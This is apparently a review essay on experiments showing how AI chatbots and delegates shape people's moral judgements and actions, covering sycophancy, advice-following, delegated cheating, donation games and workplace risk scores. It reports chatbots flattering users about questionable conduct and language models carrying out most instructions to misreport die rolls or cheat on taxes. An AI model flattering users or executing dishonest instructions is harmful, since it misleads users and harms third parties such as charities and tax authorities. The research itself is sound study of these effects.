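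These experiments, like those by Krügel and colleagues, compared two opposite messages, so they can't show whether approval made people more confident or disapproval made them less confident. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

A later project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot and used a second step to remove leftover praise and agreement from its replies. In one study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did, or make them less able to take that person's perspective. This suggests that disapproval may have produced a good part of the difference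 that Cheng and colleagues found, but it is not conclusive, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. A neutral chatbot that never objects may also be lenient.

It is also hard to say whether endorsement made people's judgements worse. In the imagined disputes, nearly everyone on the forum agreed that the person was in the wrong, so endorsement moved participants away from a clear consensus. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's account. Some participants may have been in the right, and criticism may have pushed them into apologising for something that was not their fault.

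#### Three weeks with a sycophant

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging depending on the group. A fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something questionable, such as refusing to help someone or ending a friendship. Uncritical support is riskier in such cases than for most questions, so sycophancy was probably more likely to do harm in the study than it is in everyday use.

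The sycophantic chatbot did not make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one. But its users were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, even though they spent as much time with others. They were also closer to treating the chatbot as an alternative to friends and family for personal advice. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough.

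These effects are small, but they could matter for moral reasoning even if no single conversation changes a verdict. If a warm reply leaves the daughter feeling she has talked about the care home enough, she may never hear her aunt's objections.

Offering people a choice of chatbots might not help. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

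### Following advice after the conversation

People may change a rating after talking to a chatbot without later acting on its advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with 2,302 people to test whether they would act on a chatbot's advice after the conversation ended (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

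Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The figure was 70.5% among people who had talked about relationships, where moral questions probably come up most. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% said they had followed advice that the researchers' software rated as consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice they received.

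These rates are weaker evidence of the chatbot's influence than they seem. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. More importantly, as with the altruistic advice in Wolff's research, people may have followed advice to do what they would have done anyway, such as phoning a sister they had been meaning to phone. The hobby group can't show how often this happened, because its members got advice about different things. A better test would be to give people with similar problems randomly chosen recommendations and then record what they do.

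Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is one piece of evidence that people weren't only hearing their own plans repeated back. But the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so the result may reflect differences between the participants or their problems.

The advice did not leave people better off. Just after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements in wellbeing, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may help, or people who feel better may be more willing to act. The trial cannot show whether the advice was morally good for anyone, including other people it concerned, such as sisters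 and colleagues.

Experiments with a single conversation may also understate the effects of repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either no information about them, a record of their previous sessions, or a profile based on a survey they had filled in. With all three versions, people said they were more willing to take its advice as the days went by. With the first two, they were also less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice at the end of the five days than at the start.

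That fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found, but every participant used a chatbot, so the study had no comparison group to show how such answers would change over a week without one. It is also unclear why people who used the survey-based version remained comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this version seemed more like a machine, which made it harder to treat as a substitute for a person. This is a guess, since people did not feel less close to it than to the other versions.

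### Advice about real money

So far, the results suggest that people like chatbots' advice and often act on it. But in November 2026, an experiment with money at stake found no sign that the advice changed what people did. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, others discussed it with another participant, and a third group got no advice.

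People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. Yet people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

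Maier and colleagues describe the evidence that advice made no difference as weak to moderate. It is weakest for the comparison that matters most here, between the chatbot and no advice. The reported statistics are compatible with the chatbot changing the amount people gave by anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A £10 drop would be a third of what people gave without advice. The experiment therefore does not show that talking to a chatbot leaves generosity unharmed, though it is unlikely that these conversations made people much more generous.

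The average could also have stayed the same because people moved in opposite directions. Those with an adviser had stated a provisional amount before the conversation, which accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations, so most people seem to have stayed fairly close to their plans. Five people changed their donation by more than £50. Four of them gave less than planned, and three of the five had talked to a human.

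The chatbot's recommendations help explain why so little changed. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it recommended giving the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When the chatbot named an amount in the conversations, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the humans gave similar advice because they came from the same population as the people they were advising, and the chatbot did because it accommodated each user's point of view.

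By the researchers' measure, 87% of the chatbots affirmed what the user was doing or planning, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Some of this affirmation may be ordinary politeness, because the measure includes building on someone's plan, and there is little reason to object to a plan such as giving part of a prize to charity. An adviser who writes only 65 words also has fewer opportunities to affirm anything.

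### How these results fit together

Affirmation went with a large difference in the sycophancy experiments and no detectable difference in the donation experiment. These results need not conflict, because affirmation pushed everyone the same way only in the sycophancy experiments. Everyone who described a quarrel to Cheng's sycophantic chatbot heard that they were in the right, so the group's average moved. People came to Maier's chatbot with different plans. If it encouraged one person to give £10 and another to give £50, it would have supported what each already meant to do, and the average would have stayed the same.

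Sycophancy might then make people more confident in their decision instead of changing their donations, but Maier and colleagues found little sign of this. People who had talked to the chatbot were more confident on average than those without advice (82.7 against 78.7), but chance could explain the difference. Those who had talked to a human were as confident as those who had talked to the chatbot.

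The comparison groups matter too. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, which is about the largest contrast possible. Teng and colleagues compared a chatbot that was trying to persuade with one that talked about pets. Maier and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot, with no instructions to persuade or flatter, with no adviser. This last comparison is closest to the choice people face when deciding whether to ask a chatbot, but it also makes a difference hardest to detect.

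People in the UK trial often followed the chatbot's advice, which is compatible with the unchanged donations. A person who plans to give £30, hears from the chatbot that £30 is a thoughtful amount and then gives £30 has followed its advice without changing their plan. Trust ratings can also be high because people often find an adviser who agrees with them sensible.

Money may also be part of the explanation. People lose nothing by moving a slider, while giving up £20 hurts a little, even if it depends on winning a lottery. But other experiments suggest that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say about right and wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate by explaining what their money could achieve, and it outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm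 at getting people to give real money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, which takes little effort but is an action and not only a reported opinion.

In the petition research, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Conversations that taught people more tended to change their attitudes, but learning was not strongly associated with signing the petition. Stated judgements are therefore a poor guide to behaviour, and vice versa. A student who now rates the manager's favouritism as less immoral may be no more likely to promote a cousin. Someone who gave £30 after talking to GPT-5.5 may have changed their mind about what they owe to strangers without giving more money as a result.

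The chatbots' instructions probably explain more of the difference in results than money does. The chatbots that changed donations and petition signatures were given a goal, while Maier's were told only to expect a request for advice and to stay on topic. A direct comparison would use the same model and the same £97 decision but vary the instructions: to argue for giving more, to argue for giving less, to support whatever the person first proposed, or only to answer questions.

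If this explanation is correct, making chatbots less sycophantic would have a downside, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone preserves the differences between people, including their mistakes. When researchers asked GPT-5.5 for its own answer, it gave everything to charity every time. A version that pressed that answer on every user could make many of them more generous, but it would also push them all towards the same moral view.

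## Experiments in which AI acts on a person's behalf

When an AI agent acts for someone, instead of giving advice they must act on themselves, they may never decide whether the act is right. Suppose the daughter applies for a care subsidy for her father, who is one point short of the threshold. She could falsely write on the form that he can't climb stairs. Or she could tell an AI agent to get him the largest subsidy it can, and not read what it sends. She may think lying is wrong in both cases, but she will probably find using the agent easier to live with.

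Researchers have mostly studied this kind of delegation with games played for small sums of money. These games are good for testing whether people behave differently when a machine acts for them, but less useful for finding out why.

### Cheating through a machine

In the die-roll task, people see the result of a die roll, report it, and earn more the higher the number they report. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid one US cent per point over ten rolls. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents to an honest reporter and 60 cents to someone who reported a six every time. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

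| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

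In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to these four conditions. In Study 2, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them delegated and were about as honest as the people in Study 1 who had no choice.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's wish to see themselves as honest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 3, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and tell themselves that they never asked it to lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

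In the same interview, Köbis describes a follow-up that supports this explanation. People were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit", but explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse. The explanation should have reduced it if people had chosen the profit setting because they didn't understand it. They seem to have understood the setting well enough, and to have objected only when its label made the cheating explicit.

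The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have had a 14% chance of being counted as honest. The labels were clear enough that few people can have been guessing, but many may have picked a middle position because it looked like a sensible compromise. The results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, but a preference for middle positions would have raised those numbers too. Vague instructions may be dangerous partly because a dial makes reporting a 3 as a 3 an extreme setting, when it would be the obvious choice in a list of rules.

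Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, and vagueness cannot explain that drop. Köbis and colleagues had not anticipated it. They had expected more people to delegate when they could use the vaguer methods (examples or a goal), but about half delegated with each of the three methods.

People now mostly instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which the researchers tested in Study 3 by asking 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a machine, and also to report die rolls themselves. By the participants' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Participants could have written instructions as vague as a dial setting, but most plainly asked for honest reports. Doing the task in several ways may have encouraged them to be consistent, so people who only delegate might cheat more.

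Study 3 found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. A further study, in which cheating on tax took money from the Red Cross, found a small difference. On average, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and wanted humans to declare 85.0%. How people give instructions therefore seems to matter much more than whether the delegate is a machine.

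Human delegates carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

Refusing a task can change what the person who delegated it does next. If the daughter asked her aunt to fill in the subsidy form and the aunt wouldn't write that he can't climb stairs, the daughter would have to reconsider, whereas an agent that complied wouldn't prompt her to.

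### Sharing money through ChatGPT

Only the researchers lose anything in the die-roll task. The dictator game has a more obvious victim, because one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say.

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment much longer. A comparison group had a plain computer program that followed the same steps. People who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less, and those who held it more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it.

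The plain program also stands between the giver and the recipient, so if people gave less with ChatGPT only because of that distance, the program should have had the same effect. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people treat ChatGPT as something that can share the blame.

People decided for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who already meant to keep more money may have been more likely to use it. This is less likely given that prosocial people, who tend to care more about what others get and would normally be expected to give more, involved ChatGPT more often than selfish people did. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that keeping the money troubles prosocial people most, so they gain most from sharing the blame. But conscientious people may also be more willing to sit through a long procedure, or may have hoped that ChatGPT would help them be fair. Comparing everyone who had the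 option of ChatGPT with everyone who had the option of the program, whether or not they used it, would remove self-selection.

If Tontrup and Sprigman are right, delegation is riskier for people with scruples than for people without them, because a selfish person would keep the $9 without ChatGPT's help.

### An AI or a stranger

Surveys and hypothetical dilemmas suggest that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested what people do when the decision is theirs. In two experiments, most of the 5,639 participants had a real choice between two donations. By default, $5 would pay for a mosquito net for one child, but participants could step in so that $7 would pay for vitamin A for seven children instead. The researchers carried out one in ten of the choices.

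Participants could also hand over the choice, in which case they would never learn the outcome. Some could hand it to an AI they knew nothing else about, and others to a randomly drawn participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them.

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. The results show only that an AI appeals more than a stranger, because neither experiment offered a wise friend or an expert on charities as the human delegate.

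Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate to AI partly to escape responsibility. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. But Hüholt and Szech point out that people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more likely to delegate.

The reasons that people wrote down in the first experiment suggest that more of them delegated to the AI than to a person mainly because they thought the AI would choose better. In the group of 400 who could delegate to an AI, 68 did. Of these, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. In the group of 400 who could delegate to a person, 27 did. Only one of them expected a better decision, while 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. The wish to hand over responsibility therefore led about as many people to choose a human as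 an AI.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief was often an excuse. In the second experiment, they told some people that the choice was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate to AI, people facing a real choice rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5, while those facing a hypothetical one rated it at 2.63. When the delegate was human, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. Real stakes should not make AI more capable, so Hüholt and Szech infer that people were talking themselves into trusting it.

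The effect is small, and even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale. It may also have arisen because participants thought harder about what an AI can do when it might really decide. A wish to avoid responsibility doesn't explain all the results. Real stakes raised delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to humans from 20.7% to 15.9%. If people mainly wanted to avoid responsibility, the human delegate should have become more attractive too. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people think "if a human decides, it should be me", but see AI as a different way of deciding, which gives them a better excuse. Framing the choice as which donation to destroy should have made it more unpleasant, but it didn't increase delegation to AI.

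#### Why people also refuse to let AI act

Hüholt and Szech kept the job the same and compared an AI with a stranger. Park and colleagues compared jobs that an AI might do, and found that people were much more likely to reject every AI adviser for acting than for consulting. Their study offered no human delegate, so people who rejected the AI were choosing to act themselves. The two findings seem opposite, but the daughter could prefer an AI to a stranger for writing to her father and still prefer to write the letter herself.

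Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants made the decision themselves. About 70% did so even when the donation was real and the delegate was an AI. Park's participants were more willing to delegate, letting an AI act in 62% of choices. But they were not handing over a real decision, and they had already read the advisers' advice on other dilemmas. The participants in the donation experiments had to trust an AI they had never seen at work.

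In Park's study, people refused to let an AI act in 37% of choices about personal tasks, such as apologising to someone, and 40% of choices about tasks that mainly affected others, such as screening job applicants. People who strongly preferred one value over another were more likely to refuse to consult an AI or to let it draft a message, but not significantly more likely to refuse to let it act. One possible reason is that people with weak preferences are also wary of letting an AI act.

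Köbis and colleagues found a similar reluctance to delegate. After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of people said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

People may be less reluctant to delegate a decision when it is hard. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, 41% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. These figures combine delegation to AI and to humans, and people who avoided the choice may have justified doing so by calling it difficult. But if people do delegate their hardest decisions, they will lose practice at the ones that need the most judgement.

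### When programming an agent made people fairer

Before language models became common, several experiments found that people behaved better when machines acted for them. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. They also used a milder version, in which the proposer keeps their share even after a rejection.

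In the first experiment, 197 people had 20 lottery tickets to divide. Those who programmed an agent to make the offer gave away an average of 7.2 tickets, compared with 6.4 for those who dealt with the other side directly. In the second, with 198 people, the other side offered only two or three tickets. People who programmed an agent in advance accepted 39% of these offers, while those who answered directly accepted 62%.

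The third experiment, with 300 people, showed that deciding in advance made people accept fewer unfair offers even without an agent. Participants who had no agent but listed beforehand which offers they would accept took 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% for people with an agent and 60% for people who answered as the offer arrived. de Melo and colleagues conclude that planning for every possible offer makes people rely more on general standards of fairness. When people already have an offer of three tickets on the screen, it may seem better than nothing.

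This shows that people plan to reject bad offers more often than they actually reject them, but rejecting a bad offer isn't the same as being generous. In a fourth experiment, 96 people negotiated the sale of phones with a tough buyer. Those who acted through an agent made higher final demands and reached agreement 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those who negotiated directly. De Melo and colleagues describe this as concern for fairness, but a seller who wanted more money would do the same. Only the first experiment shows people giving more to someone else, and the difference was less than one ticket out of 20 (p = 0.043). The third experiment did not test whether planning in advance makes people give more.

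The same team later tested a dilemma about self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves, apparently because they focused less on the short-term selfish reward. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected people to become more selfish, as earlier work with human intermediaries suggested. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behaviour in a game where a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss.

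Later research on the same kind of game found that artificial delegates can strengthen people's social intentions without guaranteeing that the group succeeds, according to VUB's *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially*. Groups got close to the target but missed it because nobody could correct an agent's small errors during play.

RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes the newest results, the first findings from a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. The project, designed for 3,200 participants, covers four games and agents ranging from rule-based programs to language models. Delegating made people more prosocial in the dictator game but less cooperative in the other three, where the outcome also depends on the other player's choices.

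The decline in those three games may not have a moral cause. In one of them, the stag hunt, cooperating pays off only if the other player also cooperates, so people may hold back because they expect the other player to do the same. This concern doesn't arise in the dictator game, where the other player makes no decision. The decline still conflicts with the results of the self-driving car experiments, which also involved a social dilemma.

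The dictator game result is also in the opposite direction from Tontrup and Sprigman's. In their experiment, people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, which dealt with the recipient, whereas in Terrucha and Köbis's, people specified how the agent should behave. Specifying the behaviour may lead people to think about what is fair, while handing over the transfer may spare them from thinking about the recipient. This is only a possibility, since no experiment has varied these two features within the same game.

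### Distance, responsibility and deciding in advance

These studies suggest three ways in which delegation could change behaviour.

*Moral distance* is the idea that people find it easier to do wrong when they are further from the act or from the person it affects. This could explain why people cheated more even when they had to write explicit rules. But distance doesn't always make people behave worse. In de Melo's second experiment, people who programmed an agent felt more distant from the other player but were less willing to accept an unfair split. The results for the plain program in Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment also suggest that distance wasn't the only factor there.

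*Shifted responsibility* means that people treat the delegate as partly to blame, as workers may do when a system scores their cases. It is one form of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, the ways people switch off the self-criticism that normally stops them from doing wrong. In *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Mensch and Ochasi (2025) apply the idea to AI. On theoretical grounds, they expect that people who use AI will displace responsibility, ignore the consequences of their actions, find moral justifications for harm, or see those affected as less than human. Tontrup and Sprigman offer the most direct evidence for displaced responsibility, but the people in their study who blamed ChatGPT more may have done so to excuse a choice they had already made.

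*Deciding in advance* commits people before they are tempted. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes delegation as a commitment that stops people from changing course and limits emotional reactions to what others do. De Melo's third experiment is the best evidence that deciding in advance matters, because it produced the effect without any agent.

But people who wrote rules in the die-roll task also decided in advance, and they became less honest. Perhaps planning weakens the influence of whatever would have been most vivid at the time. In the ultimatum game, that is the offer, so planning makes it easier to insist on a fair share. In the die-roll task, it is the number on the screen, and people who write the rule beforehand never have to look at that number and then misreport it.

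Köbis and colleagues could test this by asking people to write down in advance what they will report for each roll, with no machine involved. If honesty again fell to about 75%, planning, rather than the machine, would explain the drop. If it stayed at about 95%, distance or shifted responsibility would be a better explanation.

### Whether people's moral beliefs change

None of these experiments shows that delegating changed what people believe is right or wrong. They mostly measured what people did. Köbis and colleagues also asked many questions about moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. Hüholt and Szech found a change in people's beliefs about what AI can do, rather than in their beliefs about their obligations to children at risk of malaria.

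Moral disengagement would not require any change in moral beliefs. Bandura defines it in terms of people "with the same moral standards" who behave differently in different circumstances. A man who would be ashamed to misreport a roll himself but turns the dial to profit fits this description, because he still holds his standards but no longer applies them to what he is doing.

The closest evidence of a change in moral belief comes from research on negotiation. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) found that interacting with an artificial agent could change, often dramatically, which tactics and ethical norms people endorsed for a representative negotiating for them. But people can endorse a tactic because they think it will work, or because the other side has just used it on them. To show a change in moral belief, researchers would need to ask whether the tactic is acceptable when someone else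 uses it, and ask again some weeks later.

People's judgements of others also suggest that they blame AI to excuse themselves. According to Hüholt and Szech, research by Dong and Bocian found that people put more responsibility on AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. If delegating had convinced the daughter that an AI agent is to blame for a false subsidy claim, she should also excuse a neighbour who used one to make a false claim.

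## Risk scores and automated decisions at work

People in the delegation experiments could usually choose whether to let a machine act for them, but employees often cannot. A court may give its judges a risk score for every defendant, or a bank may use software to decide on a loan and have a consultant tell the customer. Several scholars fear that people who work with such systems come to care mostly about what the systems measure.

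Suppose the council that handles the father's care subsidy gives its clerk a score predicting how likely each applicant is to end up in hospital within a year. Before the score, the clerk considered that risk, whether the applicant was lonely, and how much the family was doing. The worry is that after some months of using the score, the clerk will think mainly about the risk of hospital.

### The argument that measurable goals crowd out other values

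In *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020) call AI systems "supercarriers" of instrumental rationality, the argument's best-known phrase. According to Danielsen's (2023) summary in *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace*, they use the term because AI systems can work only through logical and mathematical procedures, typically to optimise something.

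The philosopher Danielsen contrasts instrumental values, such as numbers and measures, with "soft" values, such as trust, responsibility and care. People can use both kinds when they decide, but Danielsen thinks AI systems can use only the instrumental kind. Danielsen draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who traces values to human needs, and argues that a machine has no basis for trust or care because it needs nothing and nobody can let it down. When an AI system takes over a decision, soft values no longer inform that decision, and the people who used to make it lose an activity in which they developed those values. Since emotions depend on values, Danielsen expects these people to care less.

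Numbers are an odd example of a value, because hardly anyone pursues a number for its own sake. The hospital score is meant to keep people well, and the council made a value-based choice when it adopted the score. Danielsen's point still holds if it is restated to say that the council makes that choice once, for everybody, and the clerk may then stop weighing health against other things in each case.

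A more serious objection is that language models discuss soft values all the time. If the daughter asks a chatbot about the care home, it will probably bring up her promise and her father's wishes, and the models that Cheung and colleagues tested gave more altruistic answers than people did. Danielsen, who explicitly sets aside future systems that might have needs of their own, could reply that a system can write about care without caring. That may be true, but it doesn't support the prediction about people, because the clerk can take a promise seriously after reading about it in a text written by a machine that has never made one.

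The argument fits much better with systems that return only a score or a yes-or-no answer. Even then, the clerk might treat the score as one fact among many. Researchers can test whether people do this.

### Separating the estimate of a risk from its weight

If the clerk starts refusing different applicants after receiving the score, the score may have changed who the clerk believes is at risk or how much weight the clerk gives to risk. Only a change in weight would be crowding out. Earlier experiments with 83 law students and 340 judges found that risk scores changed simulated sentences, but their results could not show which change was responsible.

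*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 people in the US, recruited through an online job site. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Both settings involve a conflict of values. Detaining defendants prevents some crimes and missed court dates, but it takes away the liberty of people whom no court has convicted. Refusing loans saves public money, but the loans exist to help people on low incomes who can't borrow affordably from a bank.

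The researchers randomly chose which participants would see a computer's estimate of each defendant's or applicant's risk, given as a percentage with no recommendation. About three-quarters of participants made decisions, and the rest estimated risks. The researchers kept these tasks separate because asking the deciders about risk would have made all of them think about it, whether or not they saw the score. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a measure of how risky the deciders thought that person was.

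In an invented example, people who don't see a risk score put a loan applicant's risk of default at 40% on average, and 20% of them reject her. Seeing the score lowers the average estimate to 25%. Without a score, people reject only 8% of the applicants they see as a 25% risk. If the score changes only people's estimates, about 8% of those who see it should reject her. If 20% still do, people with the score are treating a 25% risk as severely as people without it treat a 40% risk. A researcher who compared only the rejection rates would find 20% in both groups and conclude that the score had no effect.

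The actual results for loans were quite similar. The score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the score had changed people's estimates of risk but not the weight they gave to it. In the simulation, people rejected 14.9% of applicants, compared with 23.2% when the weight changed too. The paper's headline claim that the score reduced government aid by 8.3% comes from this difference of 8.3 percentage points. The claim is easy to misread, because simulated rejections were only 1 point higher than with no score at all. The score led people to see applicants as safer than they had thought, but they lent no more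 than before.

In the pretrial setting, seeing the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. They became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one with an estimated risk of 60%. In the simulations, this stronger response to risk lowered the detention rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, widening the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Black defendants benefited less because their estimated risk was higher on average, a difference Green and Chen attribute to past and present oppression.

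If the measurements are right, the loans result is a fairly clear example of crowding out, since helping people on low incomes counted for less against the risk of default. The pretrial result is harder to classify because overall detention fell, and someone who values liberty would want courts to release more of the defendants who pose little danger. The wider racial gap is a real harm, but it doesn't show that participants had come to care less about liberty. In both settings, people were still weighing one end against another rather than reasoning only about means, but they gave one end more weight than before.

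Participants who had seen the score gave risk more weight than those who had not, yet expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. They seem not to have noticed the score's influence. People who read ChatGPT's advice in Krügel's experiment were similarly poor at judging how much it influenced them.

The two groups had different incentives, a weakness that matters most for the loans result. People who estimated risks could earn up to $1 for accuracy, so they had a reason to follow the score closely, but the deciders had no such bonus. If the deciders gave the score less attention, they would still have thought of the applicants as fairly risky, and this would look like greater risk aversion in the analysis. They can't have ignored the score entirely, because it slightly changed how well their decisions matched who would default, but partial neglect could explain some of the 8.3 points.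 Asking the deciders for a few risk estimates after their last decision would help to settle this.

### A bank where the system decides

Green and Chen's participants always had the final say, but loan consultants at a large German bank lost it. The bank, which researchers call Main Finance, first gave its consultants software whose recommendations they could change or ignore. A version launched in 2017 made the decisions itself for private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants now enter the customer's details, learn within minutes whether the loan is approved and on what terms, and tell the customer.

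*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) draws on interviews with 39 loan consultants, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the software company. A university press release, *When artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants* (Haimerl, 2021), reports 60 consultants, but the paper's own breakdown gives 39.

Consultants who had made lending decisions before the change mostly described what they had lost. One had felt like a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Afterwards, many felt like data entry assistants. They could not change a decision they disagreed with, and often could not explain it, because the bank's staff did not know how the software reached it. Their training no longer set them apart, since the bank could now move front-desk staff into the same job.

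*Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020), by the same team, describes other effects and quotes the interviews that Danielsen relies on. One employee admitted, "I more or less don't care which loan goes through". Others felt morally burdened after seeing two customers who seemed identical get different interest rates. A manager thought staff would make "nonsense" decisions if they had to lend without the software.

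The first of these remarks seems to be what Danielsen's argument predicts. But the employee's explanation was that neither they nor the bank was taking any risk. This suggests that they had been worried at least partly about making a bad loan, and someone can stop worrying about that without caring less about customers. The employees who felt burdened by unequal interest rates still cared about fairness but no longer had any way to act on it.

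Some experienced consultants falsified data to get approvals. The software rejected people who had lived in Germany for only a short time, so a consultant could change one year to two. One said this happened when a customer seemed nice, and perhaps also because it gave the consultant back some influence. These consultants clearly still cared about customers, but they now acted on that concern dishonestly and helped whichever customers they happened to like. The software company later introduced a program to detect such changes.

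The former front-desk staff were much happier. They had never been allowed to make lending decisions, and now they felt like proper consultants. They liked having a clear procedure and being able to show disappointed customers that the system had refused the loan. One remarked that "you can't actually make mistakes". Danielsen's worry about losing a valuable practice doesn't apply to them, because they never had it. But they may never learn to judge whether a loan is good for the person asking for it, and the remark about mistakes resembles the shifting of responsibility that Tontrup and Sprigman suspected in their experiment.

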